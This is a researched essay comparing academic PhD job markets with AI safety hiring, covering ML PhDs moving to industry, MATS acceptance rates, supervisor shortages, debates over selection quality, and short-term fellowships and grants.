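Job satisfaction is weak evidence about regret. A historian may enjoy working for a museum and still wish she had started there at 24. It would be better to ask people whether they would do the PhD again, and to compare the answers of those who left at graduation with the answers of those who left after years of temporary jobs.

It is also unclear how much humanities PhDs use their training outside academia. The Council of Graduate Schools (2022) surveyed alumni and concluded that a humanities PhD prepares people for both academic and nonacademic work. But some of the attributes it asked about, such as persistence and cooperation, are useful in almost any job, and people can acquire them without a doctorate.

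### Which groups lose

The cost of a PhD is harder to estimate than the cost of a postdoc. Vitae compares median pay 15 months after graduation, which was £42,000 for doctoral graduates and £29,000 for people with first degrees. But people the same age as the doctoral graduates who went straight to work would have had several years of raises by then.

A student with a master's degree who turns down a $75,000 job to spend six years on a $36,000 stipend gives up $234,000. In 2024, median earnings for Americans with a doctorate were $438 a week higher than for those with a master's, or about $22,800 a year. At that rate, recovering the lost pay would take a little over ten years, ignoring interest and taxes, and longer with a postdoc. The gain from a PhD may also be smaller than $22,800 a year, since people who get doctorates might have earned more than average without them.

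| Group | Private loss | Social loss |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers and computer scientists who go straight to companies | Probably small, though they could have earned well without a PhD | Small, since few work outside their field for lack of jobs |
| Biomedical PhDs who go straight to companies | Uncertain, but smaller than for those who first do a postdoc | Limited, since many still do research |
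| Biomedical postdocs who move to industry | Likely and large | Partial, since few still mainly do basic research |
| Biomedical postdocs in academic research off the tenure track | Disputed | Small, since they use their training |
| Scientists working outside their field because they found no job in it | Likely | Likely |
| Humanities PhDs outside academia | Likely for some, but nobody has measured it well | Possibly large, also poorly measured |

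Counting only the unused skills of PhD holders who leave research overstates the loss to society, because they did useful work as trainees. A postdoc who becomes a schoolteacher, for example, may already have helped to discover a gene. Doing a postdoc can therefore leave someone worse off and still benefit society. However, Kahn and Ginther noted that nobody knows whether biomedicine would produce better science if more PhDs went straight into the workforce.

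Biomedicine is therefore the clearest precedent for harm to PhD holders who don't get faculty posts. Computing and engineering have very few faculty posts per PhD, yet those who leave academic research suffer little harm.

### People who train for AI safety and leave

No comparable figures seem to exist for people who trained in AI safety and then left. Fellowship programs publish the share of alumni who stay in the field, but not what the others earn, whether they use their training or whether they regret it. Even less is known about people who spent months applying and never got in.

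The biomedical results suggest that the cost of leaving depends on how closely the next job resembles the training. A fellow who ran experiments on language models could use many of the same skills in a well-paid job as a machine learning engineer. Someone who studied the mathematical theory of AI alignment may find fewer jobs that call for it. A three-month fellowship should also cost far less than a biomedical postdoc, which lasted 4.5 years on average, though the cost could be substantial for someone who does several fellowships in a row or gives up an established career.

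Social loss is harder to define in AI safety than in biology. A former fellow who helps an AI company build more powerful models is using the training, but a donor who paid for it to reduce the risks of AI may wish those skills had gone unused. A survey of people who left would therefore need to ask both whether they use what they learned and what they now work on.

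## Machine learning PhDs moving from universities to companies

The view that universities train too many PhDs is hardest to defend in machine learning, the now-dominant branch of AI in which programs learn from data instead of following hand-written rules. Faculty posts are as scarce as in the rest of computer science, and the number of new PhDs has grown. But companies have competed to hire the graduates, and universities have worried about losing the professors who train them.

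In 2004, 21 percent of new AI PhDs from North American universities went to companies. By 2020, almost 70 percent did, according to *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023). Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives more recent counts for the US and Canada.

| Year | New AI PhDs going to companies | Going to universities | Companies' share |
|---|---|---|---|
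| 2010 | 76 | 72 | 49% |
| 2015 | 77 | 42 | 63% |
| 2020 | 153 | 61 | 70% |
| 2022 | 280 | 79 | 77% |
| 2023 | 278 | 103 | 72% |
| 2024 | 288 | 145 | 65% |

The percentages in the last column are out of people who went to companies, universities or the government. Including people who were self-employed, unemployed or in some other situation lowers the 2024 figure to 63 percent.

The number of new PhDs entering universities fell between 2010 and 2015, but by 2024 it was twice the 2010 level. Over the whole period, companies mostly absorbed growth in the number of graduates. Since 2022 universities have absorbed nearly all of it, which Stanford HAI takes as evidence against a "brain drain". But the university figures don't separate faculty posts from postdocs, and NCSES found that more computing graduates became postdocs in 2024. Some of the PhDs who went to universities may still be waiting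 for a permanent job.

The growth in AI PhDs also depends on the definition. Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025) uses a much broader one that covers graduates in mathematics and computer science. There were 4,854 of them in 2022, only about 20 percent more than in 2014. Part of the steeper rise in the table may come from computer scientists choosing AI over other specialties.

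The shift toward universities has since partly reversed, at least in computing as a whole. The Computing Research Association's *Doctoral Programs* follows 63 departments that answered its survey every year. Among their US graduates with known outcomes, the share who went to companies fell from 63.1 percent in 2022 to 54.8 percent in 2024, then rose to 61.4 percent in 2025. These departments also awarded 16 percent more computer science doctorates in 2025 than in 2024, so the number of new PhDs hired by companies probably rose too.

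New computer science graduates had a difficult year in 2026, especially in software development, where AI now does some of the work, according to the Associated Press's *As the coding boom fades, computer science grads focus on AI skills* (2026). There is no clear sign that the market for AI PhDs has weakened in the same way. Of the computing PhDs who graduated in the 2024–25 academic year and had known outcomes, only 0.7 percent were unemployed, though departments didn't know the outcomes of more than a quarter of their graduates. These figures don't show whether the market has weakened since.

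Fewer computer science PhDs will probably graduate in the early 2030s. The number of new computer science doctoral students fell by 15 percent in 2025, according to the Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025*. Applications to computing doctorates at 63 departments had risen by 78 percent since 2022, so a lack of interest doesn't explain the drop.

### Pay, computing power and data

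Pay is the most obvious reason to leave a university. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) links publications to US Census employment records to follow 42,000 AI researchers over two decades. The top 1 percent of industry scientists who publish now earn $1.5 million a year more than comparable academics, about five times the gap in 2001. *How Sky-High AI Pay Warps Science* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) cites a reported Meta offer of $250 million over four years to a single researcher.

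Most people who move gain far less. According to a summary of the same study by the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute for Economics, researchers who left academia permanently saw their earnings rise by 63 percent relative to those of similar researchers who changed jobs within academia.

Companies also have far more computing power. In 2021, their image-recognition models were on average 29 times as large as academic ones, according to Ahmed and colleagues. Demand from Canadian academics for AI chips on their national computing network had grown 25-fold since 2013, but the network could meet only a fifth of it. Many companies also collect huge amounts of data in the course of business. In 2020, for example, WhatsApp users sent roughly 100 billion messages a day.

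It is hard to tell how much each of these attractions matters, because the same companies often offer all three. One test would compare researchers who need very large models with theorists who need little computing power. If computing power matters in its own right, the first group should be more likely to leave universities for the same raise.

### Professors who leave and the students who stay

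Gofman and Jin (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship*, searched LinkedIn for tenured and tenure-track AI professors at North American universities who had joined or founded a company. They found 211 who did so between 2004 and 2018, 70 of whom kept a university post. One left in 2004 and 40 left in 2018. The professors who left were also increasingly prominent. At universities that lost someone, the departing professors accounted for about 5 percent of AI professors' citations between 2005 and 2011, and almost 19 percent in 2018.

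Gofman and Jin then counted the students from 84 universities who graduated between 2010 and 2018 and went on to found AI start-ups, allowing for lasting differences between universities. When a university's losses of tenured AI professors were one standard deviation higher, nearly 5 percent fewer of the students who graduated four to six years later became founders, and those founders raised 20 percent less early funding. Departures one to three years before graduation had no clear effect, probably because students who were already enrolled had time to learn from the professors before they left, while later students did not.

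Several checks support this explanation. If the whole university had been in decline, start-ups in other areas of information technology would probably have suffered too, but they did not. A weak local economy is also an unlikely cause, since 87 percent of the AI founders set up their companies in another city. Universities that lost professors still attracted PhD students with prestigious AI fellowships.

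The effect on the number of founders is small, though. The average university produced about two AI founders every three years, so a 5 percent fall at all 84 universities would mean about three fewer founders a year. Gofman and Jin also tested nine measures of departures and found effects for only some, which makes a chance result more likely. Start-ups are an indirect measure of what students learned, and the study doesn't show whether students who became researchers did worse work.

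More recent figures suggest that computing departments have more trouble recruiting professors than keeping them. The Computing Research Association's *Faculty Growth & Attrition* counts 267 faculty losses in 2025. Only 20 of those who left took nonacademic jobs, while 105 retired and 101 moved to other universities. Departments filled 303 of the 388 assistant professorships they tried to fill. Faculty searches failed most often because candidates turned down offers, though some of them may have preferred another university to a company. The figures cover all of computing, so losses could be heavier in AI.

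Even in computing, only 17 percent of the new assistant professors came directly from a PhD, while 38 percent had recently been postdocs. Good jobs at companies give people a better alternative to waiting for a faculty post, but there is still competition for those posts.

### What researchers publish after they move

Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues found in *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (2021) that AI researchers in industry publish less than academics but get twice as many citations on average. Companies tend to hire people whose work is already influential, which could explain the difference even if working in industry doesn't make researchers better.

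A later version of the study, which covers 143,000 researchers, points to a decline after the move. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026) quotes its conclusion that researchers who spend more time in industry "produce less cited, disruptive, and novel science". A paper is disruptive if later researchers cite it without also citing the older work it built on. Industry may not cause all of this decline. If companies recruit researchers who have just published their best work, their later papers would probably be less impressive wherever they worked.

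Researchers who left academia permanently wrote 65 percent fewer papers a year and obtained 530 percent more patents, the Becker Friedman Institute reports. The rise in patents started from a low base, since the chance of patenting anything rose by only 6 percentage points. When these researchers publish less, outsiders have less to learn from, even if they do just as much research. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also stopped disclosing details such as training code and dataset size for several of their largest systems, according to the United Nations University, which reports that industry produced over 90 percent of notable AI models in 2025.

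Research topics may be narrowing as well. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) cites studies finding that AI research, especially research involving companies, concentrates on a few tasks and methods. Ahmed and colleagues cite a finding that private-sector researchers favor methods that need a lot of data and computing power, at the expense of work on the ethical and social effects of AI. Companies are probably not the only cause, because these methods have worked so well that many academics would have adopted them anyway.

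### Competition for places at a few companies

A second tournament, for jobs at leading technology companies, seems to have developed alongside the one for faculty posts. *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) studied 150,000 computer science researchers and found a major shift toward these companies between 2005 and 2020. Papers at AI conferences predicted moves to top companies more strongly than moves to academia. Since conference committees often disagree about which papers to accept, luck in reviewing may now affect who gets a job at a leading company.

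The company jobs are fairly concentrated in a few firms. Google (including DeepMind), Amazon and Microsoft hired 50 of the 149 professors in Gofman and Jin's data who took company jobs. Akcigit and colleagues found that as the pay gap between industry and academia grew, more researchers went to large, established firms. Young researchers drove the rise in moves, and they went mainly to companies at least 20 years old with at least 1,000 employees. Those criteria exclude OpenAI and Anthropic, which are among the most sought-after employers of recent years.

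Pay at the very top looks like pay in a winner-take-all market. It is less clear that companies run a tournament with a fixed number of prizes, because they can create jobs when they find more good people. They hired nearly four times as many new AI PhDs in 2022 as in 2010. From 2022 to 2024, the number of graduates in Stanford HAI's count rose by 22 percent but company hires rose by only 3 percent, as one would expect if jobs had become scarce. Two years of data are too few to establish that they had, and the 2025 rebound in computing as a whole is evidence against it. No public data seem to show how many people apply for each research job at the leading AI companies.

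Computing PhDs who miss out on a job at a famous laboratory can still find well-paid work at another company, so they lose much less than biomedical PhDs who miss out on faculty posts. The competition isn't necessarily less intense, though, because effort in a tournament depends on the gap between winners' and losers' pay, and top researchers earn millions.

Machine learning PhDs have these good alternatives because of a commercial boom. If the methods had not made money, the same growth in PhDs might now look like overproduction.

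### The AI safety researcher's outside option

Nobody appears to have measured how often AI safety researchers leave for other jobs at AI companies, or how much more they earn when they do. The closest estimate of the pay increase is the 63 percent gain for AI researchers who leave academia, but it may be too high for someone who already has a well-paid safety job and too low for someone on a student stipend.

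A good outside option makes it less risky to try for a career in AI safety, so it should attract more applicants, including some who mainly want a way into an AI company. It also means that nonprofits and universities have to raise pay or rely on people's commitment to keep their staff. This is almost the reverse of biomedicine, where poor alternatives help laboratories keep low-paid postdocs.

The difficulty is that the well-paid job may involve building the systems whose risks the researcher set out to reduce. Suppose a program trains ten people. Four go on to reduce risk by one unit each, three take unrelated jobs, and three help build more powerful models, each adding d units of risk. The program's net benefit is

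4 − 3d

The program does more harm than good if d is greater than 1.33, where d is the risk a person adds beyond what the company's next choice for the job would have added. It is close to zero if the company could easily have hired someone just as good, but could be much larger if skilled people are scarce, as the pay suggests they are at the top. The four who do safety work also contribute less if someone equally good would have taken their place.

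Researchers who move to AI companies can still work on safety, since the companies employ safety researchers. Some safety research may be possible only there, because the companies disclose so little about their largest systems. But if moving reduces safety researchers' publishing as much as it does other AI researchers', governments, universities and competing companies will learn much less from their work.

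## How AI safety hiring compares with faculty hiring

An AI safety researcher who can easily find work at an AI company loses little by not getting a safety job. How many people don't get one is harder to say, because nobody counts applicants and jobs across the whole field. The best record comes from MATS, a fellowship program that accepted 33 percent of applicants in summer 2022, its first round with open applications, and 4.3 percent in summer 2025. Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, gave these figures in the discussion below his post *AI safety undervalues founders*. Among people who completed every stage of the application, the 2025 rate was about 7 percent.

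### Applicants, places and jobs

According to the unsigned analysis of MATS admissions, 126 of 2,203 applicants, or 5.7 percent, got an offer in summer 2026. Language models screened and scored the applications, which eliminated nearly two-thirds of applicants and left 804 who could apply to particular mentors. Mentors took an interest in 519 of them and ranked 189. The 63 ranked applicants who did not get an offer went on a waitlist. People could apply to more than one track. About 6.4 percent of those who chose empirical research got an offer, compared with 3.8 percent of those who chose policy and strategy.

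Kidd wrote that applications to MATS were growing 1.8-fold a year, while the number of researchers working in the field was growing 1.25-fold. If both trends continued, the number of applicants per working researcher would triple in three years.

Others in the field guess that acceptance rates have stayed about the same for two years because programs have grown along with interest. The Pivotal fellowship, for example, grew from 15 places in 2024 to 38 in 2025. MATS's acceptance rates for 2025 and 2026 fit this view better than the steep fall in its rate since 2022 does. Both accounts could be right, because if training places grow as fast as applications but jobs do not, the shortage moves from the fellowships to the jobs that follow.

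*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of published work on hiring in the field, projects that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026. It also reports that many programs accept fewer than 3 percent of applicants. If every program accepted 3 percent, together they would have received about 75,000 applications. Either the larger programs must be easier to enter or the same people must be applying many times, and probably both are true.

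A single program's acceptance rate exaggerates how hard it is to get into at least one program. Someone who applied to ten programs with 3 percent acceptance rates would have a 26 percent chance of at least one offer if the decisions were independent. The average applicant's chance is lower in practice, since programs look for similar people and the strongest applicants get several offers.

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* gives the best recent estimate of the field's size. It estimates that technical research had the equivalent of 600 full-time workers in 2025, up from 300 in 2022, and that other work, such as governance, had 500, up from 100. Technical research therefore grew by about 26 percent a year, which is almost exactly Kidd's figure and may be its source. These headcounts are probably too low, because one reader thought the analysis had missed dozens of organizations, but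 the field is still small. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, estimated that the AI companies' safety staff might all fit on one transatlantic flight.

The number of fellows per new job depends heavily on which jobs count and how fast they are growing. The last row of the table uses LinkedIn's figure for growth in AI safety job postings, 91 percent in 12 months, as reported in InternetUA's *Компанії різко нарощують найм фахівців із безпеки ШІ* (2026). That row's estimate is optimistic because LinkedIn's definition includes child safety policy and postings can grow faster than employment.

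| Jobs counted and yearly growth | Additional jobs in a year | 2026 fellows per additional job |
|---|---|---|
| Technical research, 26% | About 160 | 13–16 |
| All AI safety work, 40% | About 440 | 4.5–5.7 |
| All AI safety work, 91% | About 1,000 | 2.0–2.5 |

The middle estimate is close to the 6.3 new PhDs per tenure-track post in US biomedicine. But the table leaves out jobs that open when someone quits, and it counts anyone who does two fellowships in a year as two people. Some fellows are students who don't yet want a job. It is unclear how many fellows stay in the field. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, which describes a dataset of more than 600 alumni, lists retention after one to three years as an open question.

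### Why posts stay empty when hundreds apply

One AI safety organization received 670 applications for a single job on special projects. Other employers have money but can't find people to hire. Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, said in August 2026 that a lack of talent, not money, was limiting its growth. METR had 35 staff and was offering up to $503,000 a year, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026).

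The hiring managers, research leads and funders whom MATS interviewed in late 2025 blamed hiring difficulties on a shortage of senior researchers who can supervise others. An organization that can't spare anyone to train a newcomer has to hire people who can work independently from the start. It also has little room for hiring mistakes, so it relies on references from colleagues it trusts. One interviewee complained that every professor calls their students brilliant. Most applicants are junior, so a post can attract hundreds of applications and still go unfilled.

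Supervision limits a field's absorption capacity, the number of newcomers it can employ and supervise in a given period. Suppose 100 senior researchers each supervise one junior, and a quarter of the juniors become able to supervise each year. After a year there are 125 seniors and 75 juniors, which leaves room for 50 new juniors. The field has grown from 200 people to 250, and it will keep growing by 25 percent a year no matter how many people apply.

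If each senior could supervise two juniors, growth would rise to 50 percent. If instead a tenth of the seniors left each year, growth would fall to 15 percent. So when an experienced safety researcher leaves to build AI models, the field loses a junior job as well as a senior researcher.

MATS's own figures complicate this explanation. Applications to mentor fellows were growing 2.2-fold a year, even faster than applications to become fellows. MATS accepted all the mentors who applied in summer 2022 but only 27 percent for winter 2026. Many people are evidently willing to supervise someone for a few months, but MATS may not consider all of them good enough, and managing an employee is a longer commitment. Some large organizations in the MATS interviews had time to supervise more people but couldn't hire them because of internal limits on head count.

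The shortage extends beyond researchers. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* found that research managers were especially scarce, although they don't need to be great researchers. The 80,000 Hours job board covers AI safety among other areas, and nearly half of its jobs at AI companies required information security skills. Experienced operations managers are scarce too, and only a few dozen people worldwide decide on grants for AI safety. Most training programs, however, prepare people for research.

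New programs target experienced people. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) lists a paid six-week to six-month residency at Anthropic for established technical leaders and a paid fellowship for senior security professionals. These people could become supervisors much sooner than new graduates could.

### What applicants complain about

Applicants, by contrast, describe employers as slow and trusting only people they already know. One senior professional went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team, including two work tests that took eight hours in total. Others thought organizations would rather leave a post empty than risk hiring the wrong person. Several people who hire for the field described screening questions about the events candidates had attended and the vocabulary they used. These questions test familiarity with the community more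 than professional skill.

Unsuccessful applicants also spend a lot of time applying. *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025) reports that one unsuccessful application to MATS took 22 hours, 13 of them on the parts for particular mentors. If all 804 people who reached the last stage in summer 2026 had spent that long, together they would have spent about 140 hours for each offer. This is only a rough guide because MATS had changed its process by then.

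Outsiders can't easily tell how insular an employer is. Someone involved in hiring at METR thought that only two or three of its staff had worked full-time on technical AI safety before joining. A critic replied that about half the people on the staff list had been around the field for four to eight years, working on projects or looking for them. Both could be true, since people can spend years around a field without working in it full-time.

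The supervisor shortage gives employers a good reason to be choosy about juniors. It is a weaker reason to turn away someone with 15 years' experience, who should need less supervision than a recent graduate but has no well-known safety researcher to vouch for them. Employers can reply that such people often lack knowledge of the field, and that some candidates with impressive résumés have done poorly in work trials. Trials are probably the best way to judge individual candidates. Some of the organizations MATS interviewed wanted four-week trials, which would let them assess four or five times as many people but leave them less time for research.

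### The two markets compared

| Feature | Faculty posts | AI safety posts |
|---|---|---|
| What sets their number | University budgets and departures | Budgets of companies, donors and governments, and seniors' time to supervise |
| Permanence | Tenure after about six years | Ordinary jobs without tenure, alongside short fellowships and grants |
| Outside options | Good in engineering and computing, worse for biomedical postdocs | Good for machine learning engineers, less certain for theorists and policy specialists |
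| Who pays | Universities, with grants covering much of the research | AI companies, a few large donors and governments |
| Growth | 1.4 percent a year in North American computer science, 2003–2014 | About 40 percent a year, 2022–2025 |
| Roles in short supply | Few, though computing departments struggle to fill some posts | Senior researchers, research managers, security specialists, operations staff and grantmakers |

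The most important difference between the two job markets is growth. When the number of faculty jobs hardly grows, training more PhDs lowers each candidate's odds of getting one. In AI safety, a trainee who becomes a good supervisor makes room for more people to be hired, as long as someone pays for the additional jobs.

Former trainees can also create jobs. Kidd estimates that about 10 percent of MATS alumni have founded something, and argues that the field gives founders too little status compared with researchers. In its autumn 2026 round, MATS added a track for founders and people who build up the field. New PhDs can't open university departments, although some start companies.

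New laws could create jobs even faster. A Massachusetts bill would require annual audits of whether AI companies follow their safety practices, and independent assessments of catastrophic risk about every four months. Irwin (2026) reports in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* that too few people have the skills to staff such a system, and that training more may take longer than many expect. Universities have seldom faced that problem because most subjects have a large backlog of qualified applicants.

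But a fast-growing field can also shrink quickly. A tenured professor keeps the job when grants run out, while an AI safety nonprofit may have to lay people off if a large donor changes its priorities. An estimate of 40 percent yearly growth over three years is therefore a poor guide to the odds of finding a job five years from now.

### Kidd and Habryka on selection in a growing field

More applicants help a field only if it can still pick out the good ones. Kidd thinks AI safety can, because grantmakers and the more advanced programs can keep their standards high even if outreach brings in many weak candidates. He argues that growth can be worthwhile even if it lowers average quality. Oliver Habryka, who runs the nonprofit behind the forum LessWrong, disagreed in the discussion of Kidd's post. He argued that people who feel unfairly excluded will try to game the selection process, which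 makes every sign of talent less reliable.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 applicants are strong, and a filter passes 80 percent of the strong ones and 5 percent of the others. Then 80 of the 125 people who pass, or 64 percent, are strong. The table shows what could happen if the number of applicants grew to 5,000.

| Applicants | Strong applicants | Share of others who pass | Strong share of those who pass |
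|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 5% | 64% |
| 5,000 | 500 | 5% | 64% |
| 5,000 | 200 | 5% | 40% |
| 5,000 | 500 | 10% | 47% |

Growth alone does not lower average quality. Quality falls if the newcomers are weaker on average (third row) or if weak applicants learn to look strong (last row), which is Habryka's main worry. The number of strong people who pass still rises in every case, from 80 to at least 160. Whether that makes up for a lower average depends on how much harm the weaker entrants do.

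Habryka thought it obvious that the median MATS participant had become worse over the previous few rounds, and said that half of participants could not really explain why AI might be an existential risk. Kidd said this was incorrect, because mentors' ratings, job placements and coding scores had all consistently risen. He also cited the falling acceptance rate, but Habryka replied that the rate would also fall if his own theory were right.

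Much of their disagreement concerns what makes a good researcher. Habryka suspected that ratings had risen because more mentors now wanted little besides machine learning skill. Kidd said this was basically correct and considered it a good thing. He thought the average fellow spent much more time on experiments, and less on reading about strategy, than three years earlier. So the filter may have become better at finding the people Kidd wants and worse at finding those Habryka wants.

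The other evidence is thin. Coding scores did not predict mentors' ratings among people who got in, so higher scores don't settle the question. One participant in both an early and a recent round thought that quality had gone down slightly, but that the early round had more very incompetent people. This would fit a stricter filter that excludes the worst applicants along with some unusual good ones. Habryka asked whether MATS could break down its ratings by mentor. If the same mentors rated recent fellows more highly than earlier ones, that would be much better evidence for Kidd's view.

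Gaming does seem to happen elsewhere in the field. Recruiters have described résumés that matched a job description too closely to be authentic, and applicants who couldn't discuss the experience they had listed. Employers can guard against this by relying more on references from people they know, which are harder to fake. Habryka's concern may therefore help explain why outsiders find AI safety hiring so insular.

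### AI agents and junior jobs

AI can now do some of the work that junior researchers learn from. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Fortune (2026) reported that several OpenAI teams had stopped holding office hours to help researchers with technical problems because agents now handle much of that work.

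OpenAI published a follow-up in November, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents, without human help, completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training, but failed at 75 percent of tasks that involved writing the code that runs finished models. Researchers presumably give agents the tasks that suit them best, so the 46 percent figure does not measure how much of a junior researcher's job an agent could do.

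Agents are weaker at work that calls for judgment. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues tested models on research tasks for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the team asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Designing evaluations is a central part of safety research, so people who do it well should remain in demand for now.

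The employers MATS interviewed expected to need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years. They already found that senior engineers got more out of AI tools, because they noticed and corrected badly designed code, while juniors often accepted whatever the AI produced. At the time, employers mostly wanted people who could quickly run experiments on an existing research agenda, but many of the technical organizations expected people who can open new lines of research to become more valuable within two years.

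Automation could ease the shortage of supervisors or make it worse. If AI agents answer most of a junior's technical questions, each senior can supervise more people. But a senior might also give the work to an agent instead of hiring a junior. In the earlier example, if there were only one junior for every two seniors, the field's growth would fall from 25 to 12.5 percent a year. Each organization would save time, but the field would train fewer future supervisors. No public count separates junior from senior safety jobs over time, so it is too early to say which effect is larger.

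### Which premises hold in AI safety

1. *The prizes are few, and employers award them by rank.* This holds for fellowships like MATS. It mostly fails for senior jobs. Employers who leave a post empty because nobody is good enough are applying a fixed standard, not running a tournament. Even some fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for.

2. *The number of entrants does not adjust to the number of prizes.* This seems true so far, since applications to MATS have grown much faster than the number of working researchers. But the number of jobs is also growing far faster than the number of faculty posts ever did in computer science. A long hiring slump would be a better test of whether poor odds put people off.

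3. *The people who train entrants gain from having many of them.* The evidence is mixed. The rapid growth in applications from mentors suggests that they get something out of having fellows. But programs that wanted as many trainees as possible would not leave places empty.

4. *Entrants misjudge the odds or discount them.* Nobody has measured this. Even a careful applicant would struggle to make a good forecast from acceptance rates that count the same people several times.

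5. *Selection is noisy, and early wins compound.* The noise is well supported. Compounding is likely, since employers rely so heavily on trusted references, but nobody has yet measured it.

6. *Those who lose bear most of the cost.* Applicants do pay for their unsuccessful applications with unpaid time. The larger costs are probably small for engineers with other offers. Experienced people who give up a career in another field have more to lose, and the current system seems worst at judging them.

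## Short-term grants and repeated fellowships in AI safety

People who can't find a permanent job in AI safety can stay in the field for a time by taking another fellowship, extending their last one, or doing independent research on a grant. Each of these lasts a few months, and funders and fellows justify it as preparation for a permanent job. Kelly-Bene was thinking mainly of people who do several in a row when he compared AI safety to the postdoc.

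Another grant or fellowship is useful training if it gives someone a better chance of a job than taking ordinary work and continuing to apply. Otherwise it only delays the decision to leave the field. Suppose someone has a 20 percent chance of getting a job in any six-month period, whatever they do. After three fellowships in a row, they have a 49 percent chance of having found one. A software engineer who applied in the evenings would have had the same chance, and a salary, so the fellowships would not have helped even though they may seem to have worked. If each fellowship instead raised the chance by 15 points for the next period, so that it went from 20 to 35 to 50 percent, the total would be 74 percent, and the additional 25 points would be due to training.

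### Grants to independent researchers

Independent researchers have no employer and live on grants from donors. One of the main sources of these grants was the Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund that in recent years mostly supported work on risks from AI. According to EA Funds, which ran it, the fund has made more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million. The average grant was about $42,000, enough to pay a MATS fellow for six and a half months at the current rate. Some grants went to organizations, so the average for individuals may have been different.

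Getting such a grant was once much easier than getting into a fellowship is now. Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, in *December 2021*, reported that the Long-Term Future Fund had accepted 54 percent of recent applications, not counting those it rejected without a full review. But in the fund's early 2025 round, applications closed in mid-February and successful applicants got their money in April, so someone whose previous grant ended in February would have had to live on savings in between.

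The fund closed in 2026 because its managers wanted to do other work and many other donors now make similar grants. EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* adds that grants to individuals were among those that caused legal complications and took disproportionate time. About $2.8 million of the remaining money will go to existing applicants and similar projects, mostly through Lightcone Commons, a new platform where individuals can also apply and donors choose which evaluators' advice to follow. Its organizers expect to distribute about $20 million in the first round and hope to hold another every three months.

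The other $0.9 million or so will help start a successor, the Transformative AI Fund. The fund takes applications from individuals at any time and expects most grants to be below $150,000, but it mainly aims to help new organizations start. EA Funds argues that the field already has many programs for developing people and too few organizations to employ them. If the new fund succeeds, some people who would have needed another fellowship may find a job instead.

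The largest donor, Coefficient Giving, also pays for career changes. Its *Career development and transition funding* gives examples of people who might spend three to six months studying or exploring careers. The donor aims to review proposals within six weeks. Recipients must report any other income, and the donor may then change the grant, so part-time work may not leave them much better off.

One recipient, Bryce Cai, got three to six months of support to move into technical AI safety. He used it to take an internship at SecureBio, which then hired him, and he estimates that the move would have taken several months longer without the grant. Another, Cecil Abungu, used one grant for two six-month research periods and a second for a PhD. Coefficient Giving chose these success stories, so they don't show how often such grants lead to jobs.

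### For and against working alone

Marius Hobbhahn, co-founder of the safety organization Apollo Research, has argued that independent research suits only a few people, and only for a while. He thought people with families or established careers were rarely willing to take the risk, and that women were less keen on it than men, though he had only anecdotes to support the claim about women. He argued that most people are happier and more productive in a team, so he wanted donors to help start more organizations that could offer full-time jobs.

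Fellowships also put off people with established careers. *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* calls it a bit unreasonable to expect them to quit a job and take a large pay cut for a three-month program with no guarantee of work afterward. A field that relies on short fellowships and grants will therefore tend to select people who can manage without job security, whether or not they are the best researchers.

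*Stop Applying And Get To Work* argues for starting independent work without waiting for approval. Its author spent about seven months mainly applying for jobs and fellowships, and found it discouraging. The advice is only for people who expect transformative AI soon, have struggled to get a position, can motivate themselves, and have enough savings. Few people meet all four conditions, so this is compatible with Hobbhahn's view. For those who do, research has a clear advantage over another 20-hour application because, if it goes well, they have something to show an employer.

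Hobbhahn also saw a use for short-term funding. A group of two to five people could work together for six months to find out whether they should start an organization, and disband if not. The trial sets a date for deciding whether to continue, which someone working alone on successive grants may never have.

### How many fellows take another fellowship

Christopher Clay compiled the best available data from the profiles of 647 people who had taken part in any of nine relatively advanced fellowships. His *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* reports how many had done another fellowship before or afterward. The table shows the five largest programs.

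| Program | People | Did another fellowship before | Did another afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine programs | 647 | 12.4% | 11.1% |
| MATS | 218 | 15.1% | 6.9% |
| GovAI | 118 | 12.7% | 10.2% |
| ERA | 84 | 9.5% | 20.2% |
| Pivotal | 67 | 11.9% | 14.9% |
| Talos | 62 | 17.7% | 19.4% |

ERA seems to prepare people for other programs, while MATS is more often their last fellowship. Long chains of fellowships look rare, since Clay's totals imply that only 13 people, or 2 percent, had done fellowships both before and after the one he listed them under.

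But the data probably understate how many people live on successive fellowships and grants. They include current participants, who haven't had time to do another fellowship. If a fifth of the 647 were still in their programs, about 14 percent of the rest would have gone on to another. Clay also found only people who mentioned their fellowship on LinkedIn, and he thought people were less likely to list less competitive programs. Most importantly, he counted fellowships but not extensions or grants, so someone who did one fellowship and then lived on grants for two years would look like someone who got a job right away.

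Clay thought it inefficient that more than a tenth of alumni did another fellowship. A reader replied that a fellowship provides funding and mentoring for a career change, which might take three months for some people and six for others. This is a good argument for allowing a second fellowship, since six months is not long to change careers, but it is much less convincing for a fourth or fifth.

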